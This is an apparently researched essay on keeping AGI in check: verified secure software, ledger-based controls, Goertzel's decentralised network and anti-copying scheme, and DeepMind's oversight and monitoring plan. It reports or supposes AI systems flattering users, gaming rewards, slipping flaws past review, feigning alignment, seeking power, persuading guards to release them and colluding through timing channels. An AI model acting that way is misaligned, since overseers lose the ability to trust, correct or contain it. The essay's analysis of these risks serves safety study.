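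The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 1.2 million lines deal with the encryption protocol, and another 5.3 million connect it to the machine code that runs on a phone. To test the method, the researchers put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that both times, the system proved that the altered version was insecure.

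Other teams have had similar success. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated CompCert and its proofs into Lean in six weeks, although translating a proof is easier than inventing one. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that agents generated about 5,100 theorems and 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic programs. The team estimates that this cost a few dollars per line of program code, though the figure varied widely.

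At $3 per line, verifying a program of 10,000 lines would cost $30,000, and verifying the Linux kernel would cost $120 million. The kernel would almost certainly cost more than that, because it has to work with thousands of different devices, while cryptographic programs are short and have precise specifications. But cost may no longer be the main obstacle to verifying small programs that protect something valuable.

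Results on seL4 itself were less impressive earlier in the year. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), from March, describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem from the seL4 proofs but couldn't correctly apply a technique needed to prove it. A month later, *PROMISE* (2026) used 223 seL4 theorems as a demanding test of models, some of them much older. These papers don't show what the best agents can do now, but they suggest that success with cryptography won't immediately carry over to operating systems.

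A relatively simple program can check each step of a proof, so even a misaligned AI couldn't easily pass off a false proof as a true one. People still have to trust the specification, however, because software can be proved correct and still be dangerous if its specification omits an important requirement. DeepMind's experts reviewed every specification for Signal. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that somebody has to write a specification for every application, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong when real people use it. Correct behaviour is much harder to define for a hospital's record system than for an encryption program.

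AI is also making it easier for individuals to build small secure systems. Shimizu used an automated tool to check 13 properties of QEDOS, such as whether it could connect to an unapproved server, and QEDOS passed every check. The tool examines the program only within set limits, and Shimizu doesn't claim to have proved the whole system free of errors.

AI makes secure software cheaper to write, but companies still have to replace old equipment, retrain staff and accept slower programs. The increase in attacks may do more than cheaper software to persuade them to switch. When new exploits cost about $1,280 each, hackers can afford to attack small companies too, so those companies can no longer assume they aren't worth attacking. Peterson and colleagues expected sophisticated attacks to persuade companies to switch, but warned that the attacks might also destroy so much software that rebuilding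 it securely would be difficult.

### Many AGIs checking one another

Even on secure computers, an AGI could do a lot of harm if its owner gave it a lot of power, which is why Peterson and colleagues also want many AGIs with different owners. They argue that civilisation already has experience with superintelligences, because large companies and governments can do things that no individual can. These institutions have different goals, and competition, laws and constitutions mostly keep them in check. The framers of the American constitution concentrated on preventing tyranny instead of designing an ideal government, and Peterson and colleagues recommend the same approach to AGI. If no AGI can take over, designers don't have to settle what humanity ultimately wants, a question on which philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years.

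This would be easiest if AGI developed gradually. But Peterson and colleagues agree with Bostrom that a sudden leap is more likely, in which one AGI might get far ahead of the others. They argue that any developer who can give the first AGI a good goal should also be able to prevent it from taking over. That developer could then deploy many copies for different owners.

This answer assumes that the developers can control the AGI and are willing to give up their lead. If they can't control it, copying it only produces more uncontrolled AGIs. The comparison with companies is also weaker for a sudden leap, because a company can do many tasks only as fast as its employees can think. Governments usually have time to respond when a company becomes too powerful, but an AGI that improved itself within days might leave its rivals no time to respond.

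The AGIs could also collude against people. Cartels between companies often collapse because a member cheats or an employee talks. Copies of one model might keep an agreement better, since each could predict what the others would do. Capability-based security makes collusion harder by controlling which programs can communicate. In QEDOS, for example, the compartment with the key can't communicate directly with the one that connects to the servers. But programs that share a processor may be able to signal to each other through timing, which seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover.

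Peterson and colleagues themselves raise the further problem that people may lose their bargaining power. Companies serve people's interests today largely because people have labour or money to offer in return. Once AGI can do all their work better, most people will have neither a useful skill nor much capital. The AGIs could then keep each other perfectly in check and trade peacefully among themselves while most people became poor.

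They propose an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler called Inheritance Day, when everyone alive would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Most of each share would stay in a trust at first, so that inexperienced owners couldn't waste it all. They admit that nobody knows how to define an equal share. A more basic difficulty is that a claim to a distant asteroid is valuable only if someone enforces it, and by then the enforcers would probably depend on AGIs.

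Countries could also start a war while preparing a common defence. Peterson and colleagues discuss this problem for advanced nanotechnology, where they want all countries to deploy a shared defence system at the same time. Whoever could build the system first might use the technology to attack instead. Even a country that wanted peace might attack because it feared that another would. Suppose a country expects to lose 20 units by striking first, 100 by being the victim of a first strike, and nothing if there is peace. It expects to lose less by striking whenever it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 20 per cent. Its rivals can do the same calculation, which gives every country more reason to fear an attack. Peterson and colleagues see "no simple answer" to this. A joint deployment of AGIs could create the same temptation if the first country to finish expected a decisive advantage.

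### What secure computers cannot stop

An AGI may not need to break into a computer if it can persuade someone to let it in. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence on a secure, isolated machine could talk its guards into releasing it, even if it could communicate only through text. Peterson and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that people are that gullible and suggest testing it before AGI arrives. Guards are better placed to resist than most people, because they know to be suspicious. An AGI at large could try millions of people who don't know they are talking to one, and would need to persuade only a few. Capability-based security would limit the damage, because a deceived employee could hand over only their own access.

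Secure computers also can't stop an AGI from doing harm with access its owner deliberately gave it. If a company lets an AGI spend the company's money, the bank's computers will correctly approve the payments, whatever the AGI is trying to achieve.

Secure computers also would not stop an AGI from explaining to a terrorist how to make a virus that infects people, since it could do that without breaking into anything. Peterson and colleagues think that preventing biological attacks would require monitoring even small laboratories, to a degree comparable with a pervasive surveillance state. They would prefer an automatic system that reveals information to people only when it detects something that everyone has agreed in advance is suspicious. Secure computers would give people more reason to trust that nobody could misuse such a system. One early attempt they cite is ThinThread, a US National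 Security Agency programme that kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

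## Could a decentralised network keep AGI in check?

Even secure computers will carry out whatever an AGI's owner has authorised. One way round this is to build an AGI with no owner. It would run on many people's computers, connected by an open protocol (a published set of rules that any computer can follow), and no single company or government could redirect it. Unlike someone who downloads an open model, each participant would hold only part of the AGI.

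Such proposals borrow two technologies from cryptocurrencies. A distributed ledger, or blockchain, is a record stored in identical copies on many computers. The computers add an entry only when enough of them agree that it follows the rules. A smart contract is a program on such a ledger that carries out an agreement automatically once the parties have met its conditions.

### Carlson's eleven controls

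Kristen Carlson's *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) proposes eleven controls, most of which would operate through a ledger. She took published lists of ways AGI could go wrong and asked what would prevent each one. She considers the controls necessary and sufficient to prevent most of these disasters, but has no formal proof and wants extensive simulations as well.

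| Control | How it is supposed to bind an AGI |
|---|---|
| Market licences | The AGI needs permission from the owners of each critical technology |
| Ethics on the ledger | Anyone can read the AGI's basic values, and nobody can secretly change them |
| A moral rule on the ledger | The AGI may not use force or fraud |
| Behaviour control | The values stand at the top of the hierarchy that selects the AGI's actions |
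| Identity codes | People can specify exactly which component they are withholding, or which one failed |
| Configuration checks | Each component tests whether its setup is correct and can shut itself down |
| Verified identity | The AGI can't impersonate an official or a safer AGI |
| Smart contracts | The rules take effect as fast as the AGI acts |
| Decentralised programs | No single party can unlock or alter critical code |
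| Audit trail | Investigators can trace every use of a component |
| Ostracism | People and other AIs can sign petitions that automatically cut the AGI off from resources |

Suppose an AGI must request a licence for an algorithm that would let it reprogram itself. A smart contract checks its identity, declared values and record in safety tests. A group of approved signatories then votes, and Carlson suggests requiring two thirds or all of them to agree. The AGI also has to pay for computing time with a special token, which could be programmed to flag requests that grow exponentially. If the AGI later breaks the terms, any party to the contract can have the algorithm shut down.

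The default throughout is to stop, which Carlson compares with cell division, where a cell can't enter the next stage until it has passed certain tests. She thinks the checks have to be automatic because a malevolent AGI could arise within a fraction of a second, long before a person could react.

Her network would therefore have open rules but closed technology. She argues that if anyone can obtain an AGI and add goals to it, somebody is certain to misuse it. She prefers market licences to government ones because she thinks many private authorities are harder to corrupt than a single central one. She may be right, but owners who earn money from each licence have a reason to grant too many.

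### Where the controls stop working

A ledger can record and enforce only what passes through it. A developer with its own chips and algorithm can operate without a licence, and so can someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. Carlson accepts that in some cases there is no solution if the dangerous means are already available. Her plan would work better if advanced chips could run only licensed programs, but then the few companies that make the chips would have the kind of central control she wants to avoid.

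Putting an AGI's values on a ledger also proves only that nobody has changed the text. Whether the AGI acts on those values depends on the behaviour control, the one part of the plan that a ledger can do little to supply. Carlson's ideal is a system whose every action follows logically from its stated values. Today's neural networks don't work that way, and she admits that much development may still be needed.

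Carlson's rule defines moral behaviour as voluntary exchange, because people disagree about values but can usually tell whether they agreed to a deal. But she notes that an AGI could gain unlimited control without lying or threatening, by persuading people to hand over one resource after another. Her rule may not stop an AGI that understands human psychology well enough to manipulate people. She also has no guaranteed answer to AGI taking everyone's job, though she suggests that people trade technology for resources while they still have something to offer.

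The controls also don't deal with a single AGI that has become more powerful than everything else. Carlson proposes preventing this by storing the technology for each new generation of AGIs on the ledger and requiring many existing AGIs to agree before anyone can use it. Her example is 500 competing AGIs, which she compares to a reliable machine built from unreliable parts.

How well the network works as a check depends on whether its AGIs fail independently. Suppose that each of the 500 AGIs has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned and that two thirds must approve the next generation. If the chances are independent, about 50 will be misaligned, and the probability of reaching the 334 needed for a two-thirds majority is practically zero. If all 500 are copies of one model, they share any hidden flaw, so they are either all aligned or all misaligned, and the probability of a bad vote is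 10 per cent, the same as with a single AGI.

### Goertzel's seven conditions

Goertzel leads SingularityNET, a project for decentralised AI. He wrote *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe* in 2026 in answer to Anthropic, which wanted to preserve the option of slowing AI down, and OpenAI, which wanted the United States to stay ahead while strengthening its defences. He thinks both companies mistake one part of the solution for the whole. He also thinks seven conditions determine whether an open or a closed approach is safer, and claims that his own design does well on them. The design would use a ledger called ASI Chain to run Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and evolutionary search.

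The answer depends partly on whether AGI needs giant computers. Governments can find giant computers and limit their use, but they can't do this if AGI can run on ordinary machines scattered around the world, and then keeping AGI closed is no longer possible. Goertzel says that Hyperon doesn't need giant data centres, partly because it can use training methods in which each part of a neural network learns mostly from nearby parts. He concludes that a pause would be unenforceable, but this is a consequence of his own project succeeding. If a company with a giant data centre builds AGI first, governments could still monitor it, at least for a while, so Hyperon would remove a safeguard that might otherwise exist.

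Keeping an AGI in check also depends on observability, which means whether people can tell what it is doing, whether it has rewritten its own code and whether anyone has copied it. People mostly have to infer a neural network's goals from its behaviour. Hyperon's logical component produces chains of reasoning that people can read, and its evolutionary component produces ordinary programs. This is an advantage over an entirely neural system, but nobody could read billions of steps, and Hyperon's neural parts would still be hard to interpret.

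Observability matters more if AGI improves quickly. Goertzel doesn't claim to know how quickly it will improve, but in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expected a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, and possibly sooner. He argues that people can follow Hyperon's improvements more easily because they happen in small, readable steps, but small steps would be little help if the system took thousands of them overnight.

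The danger also depends on how easily someone can copy the AGI and whether the larger network stays ahead of the copy. Goertzel accepts that ordinary open weights offer little protection against this, but claims that his network would do better because its intelligence comes from a constantly updated model of the world shared by many cooperating agents. Someone who copied the code would lose the connections to those agents, and the network would pull further ahead of the copy as more people joined. This argument assumes that a network gains intelligence faster by adding participants than a single company does by adding chips. So far, the most capable models have come from companies with large data centres, and no decentralised network has matched them.

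The answer also depends on the balance between attack and defence. Goertzel expects thousands of participants to find and repair faults quickly, which he compares to an immune system. He concedes that this wouldn't be enough in fields where attackers have a lasting advantage and the harm is irreversible, especially engineered biology.

The remaining condition is stewardship, meaning that those in charge want what is good for people and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel argues that a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own power, while a network would serve some blend of its participants' aims. But the participants are not representative of humanity, since someone without a computer or any tokens would have no more influence over the network than over OpenAI.

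### Making a stolen copy useless

The design depends most on preventing copying, because a criminal with a private copy can ignore the network's governance, however good it is. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel proposes a method to prevent copying that he calls cryptographic laterality. It protects Hyperon's inference control, the component that chooses which step of reasoning to take next. A computer can easily carry out a logical step, but there are so many possible steps that a system that chooses badly will rarely make progress.

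The method works as follows:

1. Hyperon solves problems slowly at first, records which steps led to a solution, and uses these patterns to choose better steps next time.
2. It does this in many fields, such as biology and finance, and combines the patterns into general ones. Someone who copies only the biology part gets a much less capable system.
3. The network splits the combined patterns into pieces and spreads them over many computers, so that no machine ever stores a readable copy.
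4. When an agent needs to choose its next step, a group of these computers calculates the answer together. The agent learns only the answer, such as which question to investigate next or that the network refuses to help.
5. The group has to include computers with the kinds of knowledge that the problem requires. A question that involves biology, chemistry and security might need approval from trusted computers in each field, as well as independent checkers, while a harmless question might need no group at all.

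The third and fourth steps use established techniques, secret sharing and multiparty computation. For example, someone who wants to hide the number 7 can choose two random digits, say 4 and 8, and then a third, 5, that makes the sum end in 7 (4 + 8 + 5 = 17). Each digit goes to a different computer. Any two of the digits reveal nothing about the secret, because the third could be anything. Suppose the number 6 is then hidden in the same way as 9, 1 and 6. If each computer adds its own two digits and keeps only the last digit, the results are 3, 9 and 1. These sum to 13, which ends in 3, as does 7 + 6. The computers have added the two numbers without any of them having access to either. Real systems can do more complicated calculations, and can be set up to work even when some of the computers are offline, as long as enough others are available.

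This is much slower than ordinary computing, so Goertzel would protect only the choice of steps and leave most of the reasoning unencrypted. He expects the system to lose little ability, because there are many good ways to choose steps and designers can pick one that is hard to steal.

The goal is to keep three quantities in the right order:

ability of the best copy anyone can steal < danger line < ability of the whole network

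The danger line is the level of ability at which a detached copy could contribute to a catastrophe. A copy stays below this line only if its reasoning fails when enough of the right computers are missing. Having many computers take part isn't enough, because most of them might contribute nothing important.

If the method works, a thief can't steal the AGI by copying a file. They would have to take control of enough computers, imitate the network by studying its answers, or build a rival network. Goertzel considers imitation the main remaining threat. He would limit and audit requests and keep the patterns changing, so that an imitation soon goes out of date. Anthropic's experience with distillation suggests such auditing is difficult.

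He lists several other weaknesses. An authorised group can still use the network for something terrible. One person might pose as many people and supply a whole group of approving computers. A single log file that accidentally records the patterns in readable form could undo all the protection. A young network has few patterns to protect, so a copy of it loses little. If Hyperon reached human level soon after its launch, its protection would be weakest when it became dangerous.

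His list leaves out some problems. In Part 1 he promises that people will be able to inspect the AGI's thinking, but in Part 2 he hides the component that directs it. This is meant to stop thieves, but it also keeps most of the people who might notice a problem from seeing the component. Auditors could examine records of the AGI's decisions and cryptographic proofs about them, but they couldn't read the whole policy to look for a hidden flaw.

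Goertzel assumes that a system that is easy to copy can be about as capable as one that is hard to copy. If so, a rival could take his public code and build an easily copied version without losing much ability. The rival would have to repeat the learning, which might take years, but afterwards anyone could copy the result. A state probably has the resources to do this, and Goertzel concedes that a determined one could sometimes rebuild enough of the network's advantage outside it.

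An attacker may not need a system as good as the network. Goertzel imagines a group whose AGI is only a tenth as intelligent. If that is enough to design a biological weapon, the group could release the weapon and wait in a bunker while most of humanity dies. The network might be better at everything else, but the attackers need an edge in only one field, and only briefly. He argues that secrecy at a large company wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because spies would steal the technology, though secrecy could still delay it.

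### Who would control the network

If nobody can copy the AGI, whoever controls the network controls all of it, so the rules for making decisions are crucial. According to an interview published by DL Research, ASI Chain is designed to let people verify what code will do before it runs, to delay changes with time locks, and to use delegated proof of stake. Under that system, token holders lock up some of their tokens and assign the resulting voting power to the operators who maintain the ledger.

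Votes then depend on wealth. Suppose 10,000 people own 100 tokens each, and one investor owns 150,000. The investor has only 13 per cent of all tokens. But if only one in ten of the others votes, they cast 100,000 votes in total, and the investor can outvote them even if they all agree.

Buying this much influence might not be expensive. Shapira put the market value of the existing ASI token at $541 million when he spoke to Goertzel, so half of all tokens would have cost about $270 million. A large purchase would drive up the price, and a network that ran an AGI would be worth far more, but several companies and most governments could still afford it without breaking any rules. Goertzel also expects AI agents to pay each other in these tokens. An AGI that earned enough could buy votes on how people supervise it, unless the network could tell which accounts belonged to humans.

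Goertzel concedes that rich participants can capture votes of this kind. He proposes giving more weight to the votes of participants with a good reputation, involving many people, and setting constitutional limits on what a majority can do. He calls capture an unsolved engineering problem. Reputation may be harder to buy than tokens, but somebody has to decide how to measure it, and an attacker could earn it by behaving well for years.

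Speed is another difficulty. The alliance behind ASI Chain has an older network, Fetch, where holders of locked-up tokens vote for five days on each proposal, according to Blockworks' *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Token Transparency Filing*. A time lock adds a further delay, which gives people a chance to notice bad decisions but also slows down good ones. Five days is reasonable for a software upgrade but too long for stopping an escaping AGI. Automatic rules like Carlson's would be faster, but they can cover only the emergencies their designers foresaw.

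The alliance's history shows that a ledger doesn't settle every dispute. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed it in 2024 under a joint council. Blockworks reports that Ocean Protocol's foundation withdrew its directors and left in October 2025, and that companies on the Fetch and Ocean sides are now in a lawsuit in federal court in New York. The case may affect how much authority the alliance has over its networks. Token holders can vote on a protocol, but the organisations that employ the programmers and own the assets are still subject to contracts, directors and judges.

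### Shapira's objection to a balance of AIs

Shapira doubts that distributing AGI would produce a balance. He and Goertzel agree that a system somewhat more intelligent than people could kill everyone, and Shapira argues that if many groups each had such a system, one might try to conquer the rest. He also points out that everyone lives in the same world, so one AI achieving its goal can prevent others from achieving theirs. Better AIs would make such conflicts more dangerous.

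Goertzel answers that superintelligent systems would mostly cooperate. People can exchange ideas only slowly, through speech and writing, but AIs could share parts of their minds directly. He expects a decentralised network of them to become a "mindplex", more unified than a society but less so than a single mind. He argues that agents who share ideas freely can solve more hard problems than agents who hide them and compete. When Shapira described AIs as players on the same game board, Goertzel called the idea childish and said that a superintelligence would not see itself that way.

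His argument about efficiency is weaker than it sounds. Cooperation may be best for a group even when one member can gain by taking advantage of the others. And even perfect cooperation among AIs doesn't guarantee that people benefit. Goertzel himself says that a mindplex could be malevolent, and he agreed when Shapira suggested that combining selfish AIs might not help much. He relies on the individual AIs caring about people, which depends on how developers design and raise them and has little to do with whether they run on a ledger.

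The two come closer to agreeing about the period just after the first human-level AGI. Goertzel considers this the most dangerous time, because people will be trying to use the new systems for their own ends. He would rather have many groups around the world doing this than have the leaders of the United States, China and Russia each control a powerful AGI. This is the best argument for his network, but it shows only that decentralisation may be less dangerous than a military race, not that it is safe. It also leaves out arrangements in between, such as companies under outside supervision.

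He isn't asking for caution in the meantime, however. When Shapira asked whether he would double the speed of everyone's AI research if he could, he said yes, because he expects his own team to reach AGI first. If he turned out to be wrong, he would have helped the competitors he fears.

### What exists so far

By December 2026, the project had built test versions of the main components, but nothing close to the AGI the design requires. The ASI Alliance presented two of them at a conference in Lisbon (on 13 November 2025, according to its forum). One was Hyperon Alpha 1, a framework for developers and researchers to experiment with. Goertzel said at the time that the team had fast, scalable versions of the system's knowledge store and of its programming language, MeTTa, but still had work to do.

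The other was a development network for ASI Chain. The ASI Alliance opened it to the public later that month, according to its *ASI:Chain DevNet Launches With New Infrastructure for Autonomous Agents* (2025). Developers can create accounts on it, transfer test assets and try out applications. According to the alliance's description of the network, they can also write smart contracts in languages derived from MeTTa. This matters for Goertzel's plan because he wants the AGI to reason in the same language that the ledger uses to enforce rules. In the debate, he said he expected the full chain to launch around the end of 2026.

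His team has also built OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a large language model with a symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code while someone talks to it. Goertzel told Shapira that it remembers what it did and why, and that it showed more ability than he thought he had put into it. But it sometimes misunderstood its users and did the wrong thing, and it sometimes disabled itself by changing its code. The team now has it test changes on a clone first. Goertzel thinks OmegaClaw is too weak to be dangerous by itself. At the time of the debate, it didn't yet have the goal system meant to make it beneficial.

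Nobody can tell from this how capable Hyperon will become. Goertzel said that OmegaClaw's strengths don't necessarily show up on benchmarks, and that a breakthrough to human level will probably require a better way of training the neural part. Outsiders can at least use published scores to argue about GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

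Cryptographic laterality is at an even earlier stage. When Goertzel published the idea, he had a first draft of a technical paper and said he had only begun to work out the mathematics. The team could run a useful trial before AGI exists. They could protect the inference control of a weak Hyperon system, give attackers part of the network and a limited budget, and measure how much of the system's ability the attackers can recover.

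## Would an open or well-guarded AGI be safe by default?

Goertzel's cryptographic laterality might stop people from copying an AGI, but it wouldn't give the AGI good aims. The other proposals have the same gap, and critics of open release and AGI security use it in roughly this argument:

1. Open release changes who can run, study and alter a model.
2. Security changes who can take a model and what the model can reach.
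3. Neither determines what the model tries to do, because that comes from training.
4. Present training does not reliably produce the aims that developers intend.
5. A highly capable model with unintended aims could do serious harm.

If all five claims are true, neither remedy is enough to make AGI safe by default. The conclusion depends on the last claim because unintended aims might be harmless, yet people often leave that claim out. The argument also assumes that security will be imperfect. If a developer could confine an AGI completely and still get useful work from it, the AGI's aims would hardly matter. The critics can accept that both remedies reduce the danger and that training may go well.

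### How Google DeepMind divides the work

Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind uses security differently against misuse and misalignment. Misuse involves a human adversary, so the company tries to keep dangerous abilities out of that person's reach by securing the weights and limiting what customers can do. Restricting outsiders' access doesn't help with misalignment, because the adversary is the model itself, which already has the abilities. The company relies first on training to prevent misalignment, and uses security to limit the damage if training fails.

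The main difficulty in training is that people have to judge answers they may not understand. Shah and colleagues compare this to judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays better than any human judge. They propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. For example, two copies of a model could point out flaws in each other's answers while a person decides which is right. The developer then rewards the better answers. It also searches for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly, and trains the model on those too.

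If the model turns out misaligned anyway, monitoring should catch it. A system that uses little compute checks everything the model does and passes suspicious cases to a more capable system. Shah and colleagues warn against using the monitor's verdicts to train the model, because it might learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

Their reason for putting training first supports the critics' third claim. They treat misalignment as a property of the model itself, which people could in principle assess by examining the model alone, whereas assessing misuse also requires knowing who is using the model and where. This reasoning applies to open models too. If anything, the publisher of an open model needs good training more, since it can't monitor the model after release.

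Shah and colleagues describe their plan as a research agenda and misalignment as an open problem. The possibilities they consider range from present methods being largely sufficient to nobody being able to effectively oversee a superhuman system. A company that builds AGI without knowing which of these is true can't claim that its system is safe by default.

### How training can produce the wrong aims

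One source of misalignment is specification gaming, where the developer rewards the wrong thing. In a study that Shah and colleagues cite, users told a model whether they liked an argument before asking for its opinion, and the model agreed with them 80 per cent of the time. A likely cause is that the people who rated its answers during training preferred answers they agreed with, so the model learned to please them.

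The other source is goal misgeneralisation, where several goals would earn the same reward in training and the model learns one that leads to bad behaviour later. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that writes code and is rewarded whenever that code is put into use. While reviewers check the code carefully, a system whose goal is to write good code and one whose goal is only to get its code accepted may behave alike. Once the developers trust the system, they give it more permissions and less supervision. If its goal is only acceptance, it can now slip in a flaw that lets it install code without review.

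Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't want, behaves well while they are watching, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve the goal. They think this requires three things. The system must be able to plan, which they consider very likely as models improve. Training must reward some misaligned behaviour, which is common and hard to avoid. The system must also generalise from this behaviour to an undesirable long-term goal. They are least certain about this last condition, which they consider anywhere between very unlikely and plausible, and in 2025 they had not yet seen goal misgeneralisation produce such a goal.

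There is therefore strong evidence that training leaves AI systems prone to flattery and shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that it leaves them with secret long-term plans. The critics only need to show that training is unreliable. But anyone who thinks AGI would be catastrophic by default needs evidence of something closer to secret long-term plans, or has to explain how lesser faults would add up to a catastrophe.

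### The best case for current training

Developers can reply that their models already behave well. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.5 to be "a broadly well-aligned model" with low rates of undesirable behaviour. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model at the time, posed very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new worrying properties. Ben Goertzel finds this kind of result encouraging, although he doubts that large language models will lead to AGI. He argues in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong* that if training can shape the behaviour of such limited systems, people can probably teach values to better ones.

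This is evidence against the idea that training always fails. A developer doesn't have to solve every philosophical problem about values to produce a model that does what people ask and rarely does anything alarming.

Yet the reported risk has sometimes risen even as training has improved. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. The blogger Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic also rated Opus 5's risk higher than that of the models before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was by a significant margin the best-aligned model Anthropic had released, but it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of its system card.

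A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still pose more risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. In a hypothetical example, one model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000 and its successor in one out of 100,000, but the successor has enough skill and access to do 50 times as much damage each time. The successor's expected damage per task is then five times as great. To keep risk from rising, training has to reduce the rate of misbehavior at least as fast as the possible damage grows.

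Developers also evaluate their own models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card* praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits, but finds that in places it is more reassuring than its evidence supports. It doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Tse and colleagues mention a more general problem, that frontier models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

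A low risk rating may also partly reflect a model's limited capabilities. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a developer could still argue that its model was unable to cause severe harm even if it tried, but that this argument might soon stop working. Almost by definition, a developer of AGI couldn't make this argument and would have to show that the model is well aligned or that the defences around it are good enough.

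### Would the wrong aims be disastrous?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI give the most pessimistic answer in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. With these methods, developers grow a neural network through training instead of designing its aims by hand. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes little difference whether the weights are public or guarded.

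In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend a more cautious version of instrumental convergence, the main argument for this view. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI might seek them whatever its final goal. People who could switch it off or change its goals would be an obstacle, even if it didn't hate them.

One objection is that seizing power takes a lot of effort and that more direct ways of reaching a goal usually work better. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that it might take little effort for an AGI that is far superior to people, and that the AGI could seek power while also pursuing its goal directly. Similarly, someone who drinks water to stay alive still cares about other aspects of their health, even though water matters most. They concede that much depends on the kind of goal. More power is always useful to a system whose goal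 is to maximise pleasure, but much less so to one whose goal is only to have fun tonight.

Another objection is that an AGI might act on a collection of habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that training selects habits because they work, and gaining influence often works. They also expect AGI to be able to plan, since planning is so useful. They call the argument only credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

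They add a simpler reason for concern that holds even if the whole theory is wrong. Suppose we learned that superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth, able to enslave or destroy humanity, and that we could not predict what they wanted. Nobody would call the situation safe, even though the aliens might be friendly. The analogy supports the claim that AGI is not safe by default, but it does not imply that disaster is likely.

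Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, applies the strong view to open release in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), an essay for AI Frontiers. He compares a released AGI to an invasive species such as the cane toad. The AGI could earn money, rent computers, copy itself and improve its own design, and it would be extremely hard to remove once it had spread. He considers it "virtually inevitable" that such systems would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth if AGI were widely released. He expects much the same if an AGI were stolen or leaked, or if it copied its own weights to the outside world.

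Aguirre gives good reasons to think a released AGI would lose its safeguards, but fewer reasons to think people would then lose everything. Cane toads spread because little in their new environment could resist them, but a rogue AGI might face other AGIs working for people. He accepts that people could in principle build AGI and stay in charge through a deliberate international effort very different from today's race.

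Goertzel objects that Yudkowsky and Soares jump from "AGI might kill everyone" to "it almost certainly will". He agrees that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans, but argues that nobody will build AGI that way. He expects developers to start from human values and give their systems the purpose of serving at least some people. He also thinks that intelligence and compassion tend to develop together, since mammals are both more intelligent and more compassionate than reptiles. This is weak evidence, because humans, the most intelligent mammals, have driven many other species to extinction.

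Goertzel's better argument, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, is that avoiding catastrophe doesn't require "warm" alignment, in which an AI shares our goals, but only "cold" alignment, in which it never does anything horrible to us, whatever it wants. An AI with strange tastes and ultimate goals could still leave people unharmed, or even help them. Goertzel therefore rejects the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion of giving a superintelligence something like maternal instincts, because he considers that the hardest version of the problem. Sharing human values wouldn't guarantee safety either, since most of the people who caused massive destruction shared them.

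This lowers the standard that training has to meet, perhaps by a lot. But a developer still has to produce a system that never breaks the rule against harming people, even in situations that never came up in training, and that rule can generalise wrongly like any other. Goertzel agrees that every developer has to meet this minimum, whatever architecture they use. In his view, the choice between open and closed development determines who has to meet it, who can check, and who can break away.

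That is close to what the critics claim. Goertzel disagrees with them mainly about how likely catastrophe is (he sees no reason to think it especially probable) and about whether his own system would make the minimum easier to reach. Even if he is right on both points, AGI might not be safe by default.

### Can openness improve what models aim at?

Publishing a model's weights doesn't change them, so a newly opened model keeps whatever aims it had before release. Over the following years, however, openness could affect both that model and its successors.

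Supporters of openness expect it to speed up alignment research. Tse and colleagues point out that some of this research requires direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which customers of a closed service don't get. This access matters more if models behave differently when they notice they are being tested, because researchers may then have to look inside a model to learn what it is really doing. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, will eventually make it possible to detect misaligned systems that pass every other test, but in 2025 they judged that it could not yet do this.

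If outside researchers make such a discovery on an open model, every developer can use it to train better ones. This is probably the best reply supporters of openness have to the critique. But it applies only to later models whose developers adopt the discovery. It also doesn't show that anyone has to publish the most capable model, since researchers could work on a smaller open model or use a frontier one through structured access.

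The fine-tuning that removes an open model's refusals can also give it new aims. The critics are right that openness doesn't determine a model's aims, but they leave out that it lets anyone with the weights change them.

If a company openly releases a model with bad aims, a community could correct them without waiting for the company. A supporter of openness might welcome this, but the community can't make anyone else use the corrected version, and the people it should worry about are the most likely to keep using a dangerous one.

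### Can security buy time or contain a model?

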